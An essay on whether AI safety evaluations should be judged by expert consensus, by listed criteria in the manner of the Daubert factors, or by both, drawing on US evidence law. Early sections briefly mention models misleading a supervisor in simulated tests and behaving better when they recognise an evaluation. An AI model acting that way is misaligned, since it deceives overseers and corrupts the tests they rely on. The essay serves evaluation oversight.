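# Who should judge whether AI safety evaluations are adequate: the expert community, a non-specialist applying listed criteria, or both

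## Background: Frye, Daubert and AI safety evaluations

Before releasing a new AI model, a company usually tests it and, based on the results, announces that the model is safe enough to use. Someone then has to decide whether the tests support that claim. That person may be a manager at the company, a customer, a private auditor or a government official, and often did not design the tests and could not have run them.

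American courts have faced a similar problem for a century. When an expert witness reports what a scientific method showed, a judge with no training in the field has to decide whether the jury may hear it. Judges have used two main tests. Under the test from Frye v. United States (1923), the judge asks whether the relevant experts accept the method. Under the test from Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), the judge examines the method directly, using a short list of factors. Anyone judging an AI safety evaluation can use either approach or combine them.

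### AI safety evaluations and certificates

An AI safety evaluation is a test or study meant to show whether an AI system has a dangerous capability or tendency, or whether its safeguards work.

A capability test measures what a model can do. Testers give the model a set of tasks, such as breaking into deliberately vulnerable computers, let it use tools and make several attempts, and count the successes. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get the model to succeed, which evaluators call elicitation. Elicitation includes better prompts, better tools, more attempts and sometimes extra training on the task. Weak elicitation can make a model look safer than it is, because a model that fails with a poor prompt may succeed with a good one.

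A behaviour test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Testers might put the model in a simulated office, give it a goal and a chance to reach that goal by misleading its supervisor, and record how often it does so. Evaluation awareness can distort the results, because a model that recognises a staged scene may behave better in it than in real use.

A safeguard test measures whether the protections around a model, such as refusal training or filters on its inputs and outputs, withstand attack. Testers try to get a forbidden answer from the model. The result depends a good deal on their skill and patience, since an attack that nobody on the team thought of won't appear in the report.

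Certifying a model based on such tests means stating, for other people to rely on, that the model meets some standard of safety. The certifier has to get from "the model failed these forty tasks in March" to "the model would not be much help to an attacker", and from there to "it is safe to release". To do so, the certifier has to assume that the tasks resemble the real danger, that the elicitation was strong, and that the version on sale is the one that was tested. An evaluation is adequate when it is good enough to support the safety claim based on it, so adequacy depends on the claim. Forty tasks might be enough to show that a model is no better at hacking than last year's model, but far too few to show that it cannot hack a hospital.

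### Frye and general acceptance

In November 1920 somebody shot Robert Wade Brown, a doctor, in his house in Washington. James Alphonso Frye confessed to the police the following summer, and in March 1922 prosecutors charged him with the murder. He pleaded not guilty. Jill Lepore's *On Evidence* (2015) found that Frye's two young lawyers were taking an evening class in legal psychology from William Moulton Marston, a psychologist and lawyer who believed that he could detect lies from changes in systolic blood pressure. In June 1922 they brought Marston to the jail, where he tested Frye and concluded that he was telling the truth.

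At the trial, the defence offered an expert to report this result, but the judge excluded the testimony. Frye was convicted of second-degree murder and appealed only on that exclusion. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the appeal in a 669-word opinion that cited no earlier case. The court wrote that a method must have gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". It held that the blood-pressure test did not yet have that standing among "physiological and psychological authorities".

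Marston did have figures. Lepore reports that he had tested twenty criminal defendants in Boston and that other evidence later bore out his judgment in all twenty. In an Army exercise built around a fictional theft he was right about 34 suspects out of 35, where the officers who questioned them and used his test managed 26. He had also tried the method on eighteen messengers after a real theft in a government building. It failed, and he never published the result. A court that wanted to know how often the test gave wrong answers would have had to dig into all this. Under the rule the D.C. Circuit announced, it was enough to know that physiologists and psychologists had not come round to the method. (Even on the wartime committee for which Marston did some of the work, not every member trusted it.)

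General acceptance was the usual rule in federal and state courts for about seventy years. In 1975 the Federal Rules of Evidence took effect, and Rule 702 allowed a qualified expert to testify if specialised knowledge would "assist" the judge or jury to understand the evidence. The rule did not mention Frye, and federal courts disagreed for the next eighteen years about whether general acceptance had survived.

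### Daubert and the five factors

Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller were children with serious birth defects. They and their parents sued Merrell Dow, the maker of Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993), the company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused malformations in humans. The families did not dispute this summary, but answered with eight experts who relied on test-tube and live-animal studies, chemical similarities between Bendectin and substances known to cause birth defects, and a reanalysis of data from the published human studies.

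The trial judge excluded all of it. He ruled that, with so much published data on humans, an opinion not based on human data could not establish causation, and that the new analysis had been neither published nor peer reviewed. The appeals court agreed, citing Frye.

All nine justices of the Supreme Court held that the 1975 rules had displaced Frye. Seven of them went on to say what a judge must do instead. They reasoned from the words of Rule 702: expert testimony has to convey "scientific ... knowledge", so the judge must make sure, before the jury hears it, that the testimony is relevant and that its method is sound. This makes the judge a gatekeeper. To help with the job the majority named five considerations, which lawyers call the Daubert factors:

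1. Testability: can anyone test the technique, and has anyone done so?
2. Peer review: have other scientists examined it, usually through publication?
3. Error rate: how often does it give a wrong answer?
4. Controlling standards: are there rules for carrying it out, and do people keep to them?
5. General acceptance: do experts in the field accept it?

The entire Frye test survives as the last item on the Daubert list. The Court gave the factors no weights and said that judges could consider other things. The committee that later revised Rule 702 called the factors a "non-exclusive checklist" in a note printed with the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023). A method can miss an item on the list and still pass.

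Chief Justice Rehnquist, joined by Justice Stevens, objected that this part of the ruling would oblige or authorise judges to become "amateur scientists".

A later case, United States v. Gissantaner (2021), illustrates the work involved in applying the factors. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter of the reference manual on science for American judges, describes how prosecutors wanted to use a program called STRmix to interpret a mixture of several people's DNA on a gun. The program produced a likelihood ratio of 49 million to 1 in favour of the defendant having contributed. The trial judge excluded the result, but the appeals court admitted it after going through the factors one at a time. Researchers had tested the program on mixtures made in a laboratory, and more than 50 peer-reviewed articles discussed it. When a person had not contributed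 to a mixture, the program correctly excluded them 99.1% of the time. An association of forensic laboratories had written standards for such software, and the FBI and many government laboratories used it. The judges could assess all this without doing any genetics, but they had to know what the numbers meant. For example, the 99.1% covers only false alarms, not how often the program misses a person who did contribute.

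The Bendectin families' case went back to the appeals court, where they lost again in 1995. The judges noted that the experts had done their research for the lawsuit and that nobody had peer reviewed it. They also noted that the experts had not explained their methods or pointed to any objective source for them, which left the court with only the experts' qualifications, conclusions and assurances.

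### Joiner, Kumho Tire and the amended rule

Two more Supreme Court cases filled in what Daubert had left open. In General Electric v. Joiner (1997) a man with lung cancer blamed his exposure to PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals. The trial judge excluded his experts, and an appeals court, applying an especially strict review to exclusions, reversed. The Supreme Court told appeals courts to step back. They should overturn a trial judge's ruling on an expert only for "abuse of discretion", meaning roughly that no reasonable judge could have made it. One consequence is that two trial judges can rule in opposite ways on the same method and both rulings can stand. (Some states disagree. In Alaska, appeals judges decide afresh whether a technique is scientifically valid.)

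Joiner also blurred Daubert's distinction between an expert's methods, which a judge should assess, and the expert's conclusions, which a judge should not. The experts had used ordinary studies, but the studies did not establish their conclusion. One involved infant mice that developed a different cancer from the plaintiff's, and one did not mention PCBs. The Court said that a judge may exclude an opinion when the "analytical gap" between the data and the claim is too wide. Justice Stevens dissented from this part because he thought the majority had rejected the studies one by one, when the experts had drawn their conclusion from all of them together. AI certifiers will face the same disagreement, because a developer's safety claim may well rest on many partial tests, none of which would support it alone.

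In Kumho Tire v. Carmichael (1999), a tyre engineer blamed a defect for a blowout. He had his own test, which used four signs to tell whether underinflation or a defect was the cause, and some of those signs pointed to underinflation. No other tyre expert vouched for the test. The Supreme Court upheld his exclusion and ruled that the gatekeeping duty covers all expert testimony, scientific or not. The judge may use whichever Daubert factors fit, and the aim is to ensure that experts show the same rigour in court as in their ordinary work. This is the more useful precedent for AI in one respect, because much safeguard testing is closer to a craft than to a laboratory science. After Kumho Tire, a federal judge who had to consider such testing could not exempt it from scrutiny, or exclude it, for that reason.

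The rule-makers then wrote the case law into Rule 702, which since 2000 has required an expert to have sufficient facts or data, use reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. The December 2023 amendment spelled out that the side offering the expert must convince the judge that each requirement is "more likely than not" satisfied, because some federal courts had been leaving the jury to weigh whether the expert had enough data and had applied the method reliably. The National Academies trace this mistake partly to a passage in Daubert about "shaky but admissible evidence", which some readers took as permission to admit shaky evidence. The amendment also tightened the last requirement to address experts who use a sound method but claim more than its results support. In a 2018 example, a witness gave the precise location of a phone when the technology could only place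 it in a general area. Calling a model safe in a test report when it has merely failed forty tasks would be the same sort of error.

Under Daubert, a judge's power to exclude expert testimony is limited. A party has to show that its expert's method is reliable, not that the expert is right. If two experts use competing methods that are both reliable, the judge must admit both experts' testimony.

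### The states that kept general acceptance

Federal decisions on evidence do not bind state courts. The National Civil Justice Institute's *State-by-State Compendium Standards of Evidence* (2023) lists seven states that still used general acceptance as their main test in July 2023: California, Illinois, Minnesota, New York, North Dakota, Pennsylvania and Washington. These include several of the most populous states. Recent changes have been away from general acceptance. The District of Columbia, where Frye began, gave up its version of the test in 2016, Florida switched to Daubert in 2019 and Maryland in 2020, and Georgia extended Daubert to criminal cases in 2022.

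Some states mix the two standards. Connecticut courts follow Daubert, but if a method is generally accepted, they usually admit it without further inquiry. In Alabama, Daubert covers most scientific testimony, but Frye most likely still applies in juvenile, probate and child support cases, among others.

California is the most instructive state because its judges use both kinds of test. In *People v. Kelly* (1976), the California Supreme Court reviewed a man's conviction for extortion through threatening phone calls. The main evidence was a "voiceprint". A police examiner, Lieutenant Ernest Nash, had compared graphs of the caller's voice and the defendant's and concluded that the voices were the same. Nash was also the only witness on the technique's reliability, and he testified that people who used it considered it reliable. The court reversed the conviction. The justices said that voiceprints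 might well work, but that one leading proponent could not establish that the scientific community accepted them. They kept the Frye test for new techniques and described it as leaving reliability to "members of the scientific community from which the new method emerges".

The other California test comes from a lawsuit over dental implants. Sargon, a small manufacturer, sued the University of Southern California for botching a clinical study of its implant. Sargon's expert calculated lost profits by assuming that the company, which had about half of one percent of the world market, would have joined the six industry leaders, perhaps with a 20% share. He chose those six because they were innovative, but his evidence of their innovation was their large market shares. The trial judge excluded his testimony as circular. The California Supreme Court (2012) upheld the exclusion and confirmed that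 California judges, too, are gatekeepers who may check whether an expert's material supports the expert's reasoning and may exclude speculation. The court added in a footnote that general acceptance still governs new scientific techniques.

Curtis Karnow, a retired California judge, explains in *Testing the Kelly test* (2026) when courts there apply the Sargon and Kelly tests to expert evidence. Sargon is the default, and under it a judge can admit a minority view if they find it reliable. Kelly applies when a technique is both obscure and apparently infallible, because the jury might defer to it.

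### "Reliable" and "valid"

The legal vocabulary can mislead scientists. When judges call a method reliable, they mostly mean that one can trust its results. Scientists would call that validity, which is whether a test measures what people say it measures, and they use "reliability" to mean consistency. A bathroom scale that reads five kilos heavy every morning is reliable in the scientific sense but not valid.

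The Daubert opinion moves between "reliable" and "valid". In the official summary, testimony must rest on a "reliable foundation", and a few lines later the judge must assess whether its reasoning is "scientifically valid". This does little harm in court, where the context makes the meaning plain. It could do more harm with AI, where consistent results are easy to get. A multiple-choice chemistry quiz may give the same score on every run and still measure little about whether the model could help somebody make a weapon. Weak elicitation also produces consistent results, all of them too low. A certifier who reads "reliable" on a checklist and asks only for repeat runs would miss both problems.

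### Who decides, and what they have to decide

A judge rules under both Frye and Daubert, although people often summarise the change as one from experts deciding to the judge deciding, and the Kelly opinion itself contains language like that. In Kelly, the trial judge heard Lieutenant Nash, found that voiceprints had general acceptance and admitted them, and seven other judges then found that he was wrong. Daubert changed the question the judge has to answer. A judge applying Frye can "count heads" among the scientists, as the National Academies put it, while a judge applying Daubert has to form a view about the method.

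Who decides and what they have to decide are separate choices, and specialists do not always work by consensus. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, an insider's account of the rule-making, describes Eric Lander, who co-chaired a project of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). The council was reviewing forensic testimony, and Lander wanted the rules committee to issue standards that would keep such testimony valid. These scientists wanted criteria that a method would have to meet, whatever forensic examiners thought of it. By contrast, a professional association that issues a policy statement is reporting what its members accept.

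| | Do experts accept the method? | Does the method meet stated criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| **A specialist decides** | A professional association issues a statement of the methods its members accept. In AI: a panel of evaluators approves any test that most evaluators already use. | Scientists on a body like PCAST review forensic methods for validity. In AI: researchers check a test's tasks, elicitation and error rates for themselves. |
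| **A generalist decides** | A California judge applies Kelly to voiceprints. In AI: an official approves a test because leading evaluators endorse it. | A federal judge applies the Daubert factors to DNA software. In AI: an official works through a published list of requirements. |

People arguing about certification tend to compare the top left of this table, trusting the field, with the bottom right, handing an official a checklist. Those options differ in both who judges and what standard they use. Doubting that officials can understand AI evaluations is no reason to object to written criteria, because specialists could apply them. If the doubt is about the value of the field's consensus, having a specialist report that consensus doesn't help. A mixed arrangement is also possible, in which experts and generalists each decide part of the question.

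### How certification differs from a trial

The courtroom comparison has limits, mostly because of what follows the gatekeeper's ruling. The Daubert litigation settled what evidence two families could use against one company, years after the injuries, but not whether anyone else could take Bendectin. A certifier decides before release, for everyone the system will affect, and cannot wait to see who gets hurt. According to the summary of the Daubert opinion, gatekeeping will sometimes keep a real scientific breakthrough from a jury. The justices could accept that because the evidence rules are "not designed to seek cosmic understanding but, rather, to resolve legal disputes". A certifier who makes the opposite mistake and accepts a bad test cannot use that justification, because the certificate is a judgment about whether the system is safe.

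A judge's ruling is also only a first filter. Once the testimony is admitted, the other side cross-examines the expert and calls its own, and the jury may believe none of it. A certifier's decision may get no such later scrutiny. Federal judges also make findings under Rule 702 only when a party objects, as Merrell Dow had every reason to do, whereas a certifier may hear only from the developer, with no opposing party to object. So "more likely than not" is a sensible standard for letting a jury hear a witness, but it looks low for relying on the test that clears a model for millions of users.

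When Daubert returned to the appeals court, the court was more willing to trust research that scientists had done for their own reasons, before any lawsuit. Developers run many safety evaluations to support a release, so the certifier often lacks that reason for trust.

The closest thing the courts have to a certificate is found in states like California, where, once an appeals court has approved a new technique in a published opinion, later trials can generally rely on that approval until someone shows that scientific opinion has changed. Karnow expects this rule to be difficult to apply to generative AI because the product changes too quickly. He asks whether experts' agreement that Claude 3 Opus is reliable for some purpose would carry over to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is also unclear whether the relevant experts are the people who build AI or the doctors and geneticists who would use its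 answers. And when the field moves on to newer systems, a court's approval of an old one may survive as "an accidental relic", in Karnow's words, because nobody bothers to disown that system.

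## The case for deferring to the expert community

In 1901 Learned Hand, then a young lawyer and later a highly respected American judge, described the problem jurors face when two expert witnesses contradict each other. The jurors must choose between statements that each rest on "an experience confessedly foreign in kind to their own". The court called the experts only because the jurors lacked that experience. Jurors with enough of it to tell which expert was right would hardly have needed either.

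Hand proposed giving the decision to a tribunal of experts. Edward Cheng, a professor of evidence law at Vanderbilt with a doctorate in statistics, would leave it with the jury. In *The Consensus Rule*, Cheng (2022) proposes scrapping Daubert gatekeeping and asking juries only what the relevant experts, as a body, believe. His examples are mostly lawsuits over drugs and chemicals, but Cheng, Currier and Hampton (2023) point out in *Embracing Deference* that Hand's puzzle also arises for a judge acting as gatekeeper and in administrative proceedings. An official who must decide whether a developer's safety tests are adequate is in the same position as Hand's jurors.

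### Changing the question

Cheng's argument has four steps:

1. Laypeople cannot judge the substance of a dispute between experts, and they cannot learn how in the time a case allows.
2. On factual questions in its own field, the expert community is more likely to be right than a layperson, and more likely to be right than any one expert.
3. Laypeople can find out what the community believes.
4. So instead of "Does X cause Y?" they should ask "Does the expert community believe that X causes Y?"

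Cheng accepts that judging research takes less training than doing it, but he thinks it still takes far more than a trial allows, perhaps less than 10,000 hours but more than ten. Choosing between two experts who disagree is harder still, because it seems to take more expertise than either of them has. He also thinks seminars and reference manuals for judges can backfire, because a judge who has learned a little statistics may stop deferring to experts without knowing enough to decide well.

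Cheng's main example is Rosen v. Ciba-Geigy (1996), in which a man had a heart attack after three days on a nicotine patch. His expert, Harry Fozzard, a former chief of cardiology at the University of Chicago, attributed the heart attack to the patch. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge who had taught law, upheld the exclusion of Fozzard's testimony for lack of scientific rigour. Cheng finds it "utterly bizarre" that a law professor should correct a professor of medicine on a medical point, and asks whether anyone would let Fozzard check Posner's understanding of proximate cause.

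Nathan Schachtman, a defence lawyer who has litigated health claims for about forty years, is the proposal's sharpest critic. In his blog post *Consensus Rule* (Schachtman Law, 2023), he replies that eminent scientists make invalid claims all the time, and that Cheng condemned the ruling without discussing the reports, hearings or briefs behind it. Both points are fair. The example also fits Cheng's own rule poorly, because the rule gives no weight to Fozzard's individual opinion. Under the rule, the relevant question is whether cardiologists in general believed that three days on a patch could cause a heart attack, and Cheng doesn't say whether they did.

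Cheng doesn't think checklists solve the problem, because if a set procedure could settle whether a study is valid, scientists wouldn't need years of training. (Free online symptom checkers follow set procedures, and they diagnose rather badly.) He thinks Daubert has pushed judges into shortcuts. Some treat a p-value below 0.05, which means roughly that chance alone would produce a result at least as striking less than one time in twenty, as the mark of a reliable study. Some won't consider causation unless exposure at least doubles the risk of the disease. Others reject studies one at a time, which Justice Stevens objected to in Joiner.

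Cheng gives two reasons why the community should do better. First, publication, replication and criticism filter out many of the mistakes that individuals make. Second, each side in a lawsuit looks for a witness who will say what it needs, so the jury hears from the two ends of the distribution of expert opinion. Asking about the whole community gets closer to the middle of that distribution.

Schachtman disputes this in an earlier post, *Cheng’s Proposed Consensus Rule for Expert Witnesses* (2022), citing the litigation over silicone breast implants. Judge Sam Pointer thought that both sides had hired extremists, so he appointed four experts of his own and expected them to take a position somewhere in between. All four sided with the defence. The case is a good warning against assuming that the truth lies halfway between two hired witnesses. But Cheng's argument only needs the claim that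 hired witnesses are a poor guide to what the field thinks. The case supports that claim, because Pointer had heard both sides and still did not know where the experts stood until he asked some who worked for neither.

Cheng lists consensus reports, systematic reviews, treatises and testimony as ways to find out what an expert community believes. Experts would still testify in court, but they would report their colleagues' views instead of arguing for their own. Cheng defines consensus as between a bare majority and unanimity. Some experts may disagree with a position, but all reasonable experts would agree that their community holds it. So a dissenting cardiologist should give the same account of what cardiologists think as anyone else in the field.

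Cheng would turn this into a new evidence rule, under which a fact counts as established if the relevant scientific community believes it. The rule resembles Frye, but Frye governs only whether the jury hears a witness, whom the jurors can then ignore. Under Cheng's rule, the jurors work out what the consensus is and must follow it. His rule also concerns facts, whereas Frye mostly concerns methods. If the experts are divided, Frye keeps the evidence out, but Cheng would let the jury decide.

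The deference covers only facts. Cheng says scientists determine whether humans are causing climate change, and citizens decide whether preventing it is worth the cost.

### Judging experts from outside

Philosophers had been working on Hand's puzzle without the courtroom. Alvin Goldman, an epistemologist, asked how a layperson can reasonably decide which of two rival experts to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was less gloomy about this than Hand. He listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use:

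- the arguments the rivals make, and how well each answers the other;
- how many other experts agree with each of them;
- what third parties who can judge expertise think of them, including the bodies that award credentials;
- signs of interest or bias;
- their track records.

Track records are the most promising evidence of expertise, because anybody may be able to check a prediction that only a specialist could make. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the eclipse arrives on time. Schachtman similarly points out that it takes a community of engineers to build a rocket, but anyone can tell when it blows up on launch. However, a track record takes time to build up, and some experts work on questions where nobody ever finds out the answer. Other philosophers doubt that such indirect evidence gets a layperson very far. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the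 Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is sceptical that laypeople can solve Goldman's problem at all.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans supply the other half of Cheng's theory, an account of what experts have that laypeople lack. Among the several kinds of expertise they distinguish, contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field and advance it. People with interactional expertise can't do the work but can discuss it competently, as a good science journalist or a sociologist who has spent years among physicists can. Both kinds come from long immersion. Somebody who has only read the published papers has neither, and may be worse off than somebody who has read nothing, because the papers don't show which results the field quietly ignores. Collins calls this effect "distance leads to enchantment", meaning that findings look more certain to people further from the work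 that produced them.

Everyone also has some meta-expertise, which is skill in judging experts. The external kind consists of the ordinary social skills people use to spot a liar or a show-off. Someone choosing a plumber can use it without knowing anything about plumbing. Cheng thinks it is nearly useless for weighing scientific testimony, because lawyers choose witnesses who look and sound trustworthy.

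### When agreement is evidence

The second step of Cheng's argument works only if agreement among experts is evidence of truth. The strength of that evidence depends on how often each expert is right and whether the experts tend to make the same mistakes.

If three judges each get a certain kind of question right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. That is the chance that all three are right (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441). With eleven such judges the figure is about 92%, and with fifty-one it is above 99%. This is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The theorem also shows that majority voting reduces accuracy when each judge is usually wrong. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and adding more judges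 lowers that figure further.

These gains depend on independence. Goldman illustrates this with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once you know what the guru thinks, hearing that a thousand followers agree tells you nothing more. In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady argues that the principle behind this illustration isn't always true and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Some cases would support him. If the followers are themselves knowledgeable and chose their guru with care, their choice is some evidence that he knows his subject. But ten people who would have repeated his view whatever it was provide no more evidence than one.

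Most real communities fall between the three independent judges and the guru's followers. Their members read the same journals, train under the same people and use the same instruments, so some of their errors coincide. Suppose that *n* experts each estimate the same quantity, that their errors have equal variance, and that any two experts' errors have correlation *r*. If the errors were independent, averaging the estimates would divide the variance by *n*. With correlated errors the variance of the average is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times that of a single estimate. The group therefore carries about as much information as this many independent experts:

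*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For fifty experts whose errors correlate at 0.3, that is 50/15.7, or about three.

| Correlation between errors | 3 experts | 10 experts | 50 experts | Upper limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 50 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The last column shows that, at a correlation of 0.3, even a thousand more experts would be worth less than four independent ones.

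The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide to yes-or-no votes, where the result can be worse. Suppose that each of fifty judges has a 55% chance of repeating the verdict of one influential laboratory, and otherwise works the question out alone. The laboratory and the judges are each right 70% of the time. The judges' errors again correlate at about 0.3. But when the laboratory is wrong, the majority is nearly always wrong too, so the majority is right about 70% of the time, and someone who hears only which side won learns no more than they would from one judge.

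Philosophers have tried to state when a consensus indicates knowledge and not just conformity. Boaz Miller, who developed his account partly from the Bendectin litigation, gives three conditions. The members of the community must share assumptions and standards, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. Several distinct lines of evidence must support the conclusion. And the members must be socially diverse, so that a common background or interest is a less likely explanation of their agreement. Allan Hazlett similarly argues that the reason to defer to a scientific consensus is that the claim has survived testing and criticism, not that the people who hold it have authority. Schachtman, who disagrees with Cheng on most points, also argues that a community deserves no deference if it hasn't severely tested its opinions.

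Cheng is reluctant to have laypeople check these conditions before deferring. He worries that a layperson who may refuse to defer whenever the research looks doubtful is back to judging research, which the rule was meant to avoid. He also cites studies in which psychologists compared simple statistical formulas with clinicians' predictions of dangerous behaviour. The formulas did better, but predictions got worse when clinicians could override the formulas in special cases, because the clinicians saw special cases too often.

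That is a good argument against letting an official overrule experts on a hunch. It is a weaker argument against letting the official ask questions that don't require judging the science, such as whether the experts who agree work for the same company, whether they relied on one dataset or several, and whether anybody tried to prove them wrong and published the attempt. The answers largely determine how many independent opinions the fifty experts represent, so a rule against asking would discard much of what makes consensus informative.

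### Whose consensus, and on what claim?

Critics have objected most strongly to the claim that a layperson can find out what the experts believe. Schachtman asks whether a court deciding if a drug causes heart attacks should look to cardiologists or epidemiologists, and to the American Heart Association or the American College of Cardiology. He predicts endless litigation over which community is the "relevant" one.

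Evans, whose work on expertise Cheng relies on, makes the more damaging version of the objection because he shares Cheng's aims. In a reply also titled *The Consensus Rule*, Evans (2022) accepts that courts should start from the collective view of experts, but he doubts that outsiders can easily discover it. The amount of agreement depends on the wording, since many more experts will agree that X and Y are correlated than that X causes Y. A practical problem also seldom belongs to one discipline, so two communities may each have a consensus and contradict each other. Some of the people who know most may not be scientists. Evans argues that a juror trying to sort this out has only external meta-expertise, which Cheng himself considers poor. If everyday social judgment can't tell a good scientific argument from a bad one, it is unclear why it would be better at telling a true report about a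 scientific community from a false one.

Cheng partly answers the objection that the relevant expert community is hard to identify. He concedes that identifying it takes judgment in each case, but he compares consensus to the "reasonable person" in negligence law, a vague standard that juries apply every day. He mainly argues that finding out what cardiologists think, though it may be hard, is easier than doing cardiology.

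Cheng, who has a doctorate in statistics, misreported the consensus of statisticians. He wrote in the article that they had concluded that the 0.05 threshold does more harm than good, citing a 2016 statement by the American Statistical Association. In a further post, *Further Thoughts on Cheng's Consensus Rule*, Schachtman shows that the statement was milder. It warned against basing conclusions *only* on whether a result passes a threshold, and in 2021 a task force appointed by the association's president endorsed a continuing role for significance tests. But anyone who compares Cheng's article with the statement can see the overstatement without knowing how to calculate a p-value. Cheng is right that this kind of error is easier to catch than an error in the statistics itself, at least where the community has put its view in writing.

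### Late, mistaken and manufactured consensus

Expert communities can be slow to accept correct claims. For years most doctors dismissed Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's claim that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, and the two men shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2005. Cheng replies that people remember such cases because they are rare. Cranks far outnumber neglected geniuses, and a judge with two weeks to decide has little chance of telling them apart. The ulcer question was one for doctors to argue about until the evidence was in.

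His reply is weaker for communities that have never tested their methods properly. He admits that his rule would have done nothing about handwriting and bite-mark examiners until outside scientists caused enough controversy to break the consensus. He thinks this is acceptable because judges under other rules did no better.

Schachtman warns in *Manufacturing Consensus* that if expert agreement wins court cases, interested parties will produce it on purpose by holding "consensus" conferences and issuing declarations. He also asks what a court should do when the experts split 51 to 49, or 40 to 38 with the remaining 22% saying they haven't studied the question. Cheng sets no numerical threshold, partly because he thinks a number would invite manipulation.

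Real cases are usually murkier than outright fabrication. In 1997 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified crystalline silica, a dust common in mining and construction, as a known human carcinogen. A member of its working group later wrote that the decision wasn't unanimous. He added that the group would probably not have reached it at all if it hadn't been told to consider hazard (whether silica can cause cancer) and not risk (how likely it is to). Within months, according to Schachtman, regulators were citing the classification as evidence of a lung cancer risk. Nobody needed to invent a consensus here. People took a narrow agreement on a modest claim and reported it as agreement on a bolder one, just as Evans's point about wording would lead one to expect. (Schachtman calls the seven scientists who later published a rebuttal "another consensus group", which rather illustrates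 the difficulty.)

His other main example is Avandia, a diabetes drug. In 2007 a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier trials, linked it to heart attacks, and lawsuits followed within days. An advisory committee to the US drug regulator recommended stronger warnings. Schachtman, a defence lawyer, says a large trial two years later "exculpated" the drug. But that trial estimated a 14% increase in heart attacks, with a margin of error from a 20% decrease to a 63% increase, so it did not rule out real harm. Still, expert opinion can change considerably in two years, and a rule that ties legal facts to expert opinion will change with it.

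### When there is no consensus

New questions often reach a court before any community has settled them. Cheng would then let the jury decide as it does now. If the experts have divided into schools, he thinks jurors should pick one of the schools and not invent a theory of their own. He accepts this because if the experts can't agree, nobody in the courtroom can do much better than chance. In their later article, Cheng, Currier and Hampton advise asking what the expert community would be likely to conclude.

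Schachtman calls the gap in Cheng's rule "a loophole the size of the Sun", because Cheng would abolish gatekeeping and put nothing in its place where there is no consensus, which may be the majority of contested cases. Some of Cheng's allies agree that this goes too far. Caudill, Collins and Evans (2024), in *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise*, would have judges hold a hearing to look for consensus and keep Daubert for cases where there is none. Schachtman asks why courts shouldn't reject claims that no consensus supports. Cheng's answer is that plaintiffs would then lose whenever the science was unsettled, and he wants to solve Hand's puzzle without favouring defendants.

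That reason doesn't apply to certification, where there may be no opposing party, and a developer who asks people to rely on a safety claim can reasonably bear the burden of supporting it. If qualified evaluators are divided about whether a test can support the claim, the certifier can decline to certify. This follows Frye's treatment of uncertainty and fills the gap in Cheng's proposal. However, in a young field, the certifier might have to refuse nearly everything, or reject a better new test because most evaluators haven't tried it yet.

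### Is it abdication?

Tony Ward, a legal scholar, objects that courts must reach verdicts on their own understanding of the evidence, and that a verdict merely relaying what experts think lacks the right kind of justification even when it is correct. Cheng replies that nearly everything anyone knows depends on other people's word. He adds that the jury still decides everything that isn't a matter of specialised fact, and that deference has long had a place in American law. In medical malpractice cases, juries have traditionally judged doctors by the custom of the profession rather than by their own idea of reasonable care.

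Paternity law offers a precedent for deferring to experts. In the 1940s a California jury found that Charlie Chaplin was the father of a child although blood tests had ruled him out, and an appeals court let the verdict stand. After an outcry, a commission drafted a model statute that required courts to find that a man was not the father if all the experts concluded so from the tests. If the experts disagreed, the jury decided the question using all the evidence. Several states still have this statute.

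Ward's worry is partly about accountability. Cheng also replies that jurors don't explain their verdicts anyway, but this works only for juries, because an official who certifies an AI system normally has to give reasons. "The experts accept this test" is a reason, but a weak one, and people who doubt it can't do much with it unless the official also says which experts accept the test, what they accept it for, and how the official found out.

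### What an AI certifier would ask

For AI, the consensus question is whether qualified evaluators accept a given test for a given purpose. Suppose a developer submits the forty-task hacking test and claims that its model would be of little help to an attacker. The certifier asks several evaluators with no stake in the release what people in their field think such a test can show. They might tell her that nearly everyone accepts it for comparing a model with its predecessor and hardly anyone accepts it for ruling out serious attacks. She can act on that answer without running the test or examining its tasks and prompts herself.

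Without the words "for this purpose", a developer could truthfully call its test standard in the field and use it to support a claim that experts in the field would never base on it. "Qualified" is harder to define because Karnow is unsure whether the relevant experts are the people who build AI or the specialists who would use its answers. On a test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, machine-learning researchers and virologists could each have a consensus that the other group would reject. For hacking, some of the best judges may be working penetration testers who have never published, and Evans says a search for scientific consensus can miss such people. The certifier also has to watch for shared sources of error. Fifty evaluators who all use the same task suite may provide only about as much independent evidence as three, and asking more of them won't reveal a flaw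 in the suite.

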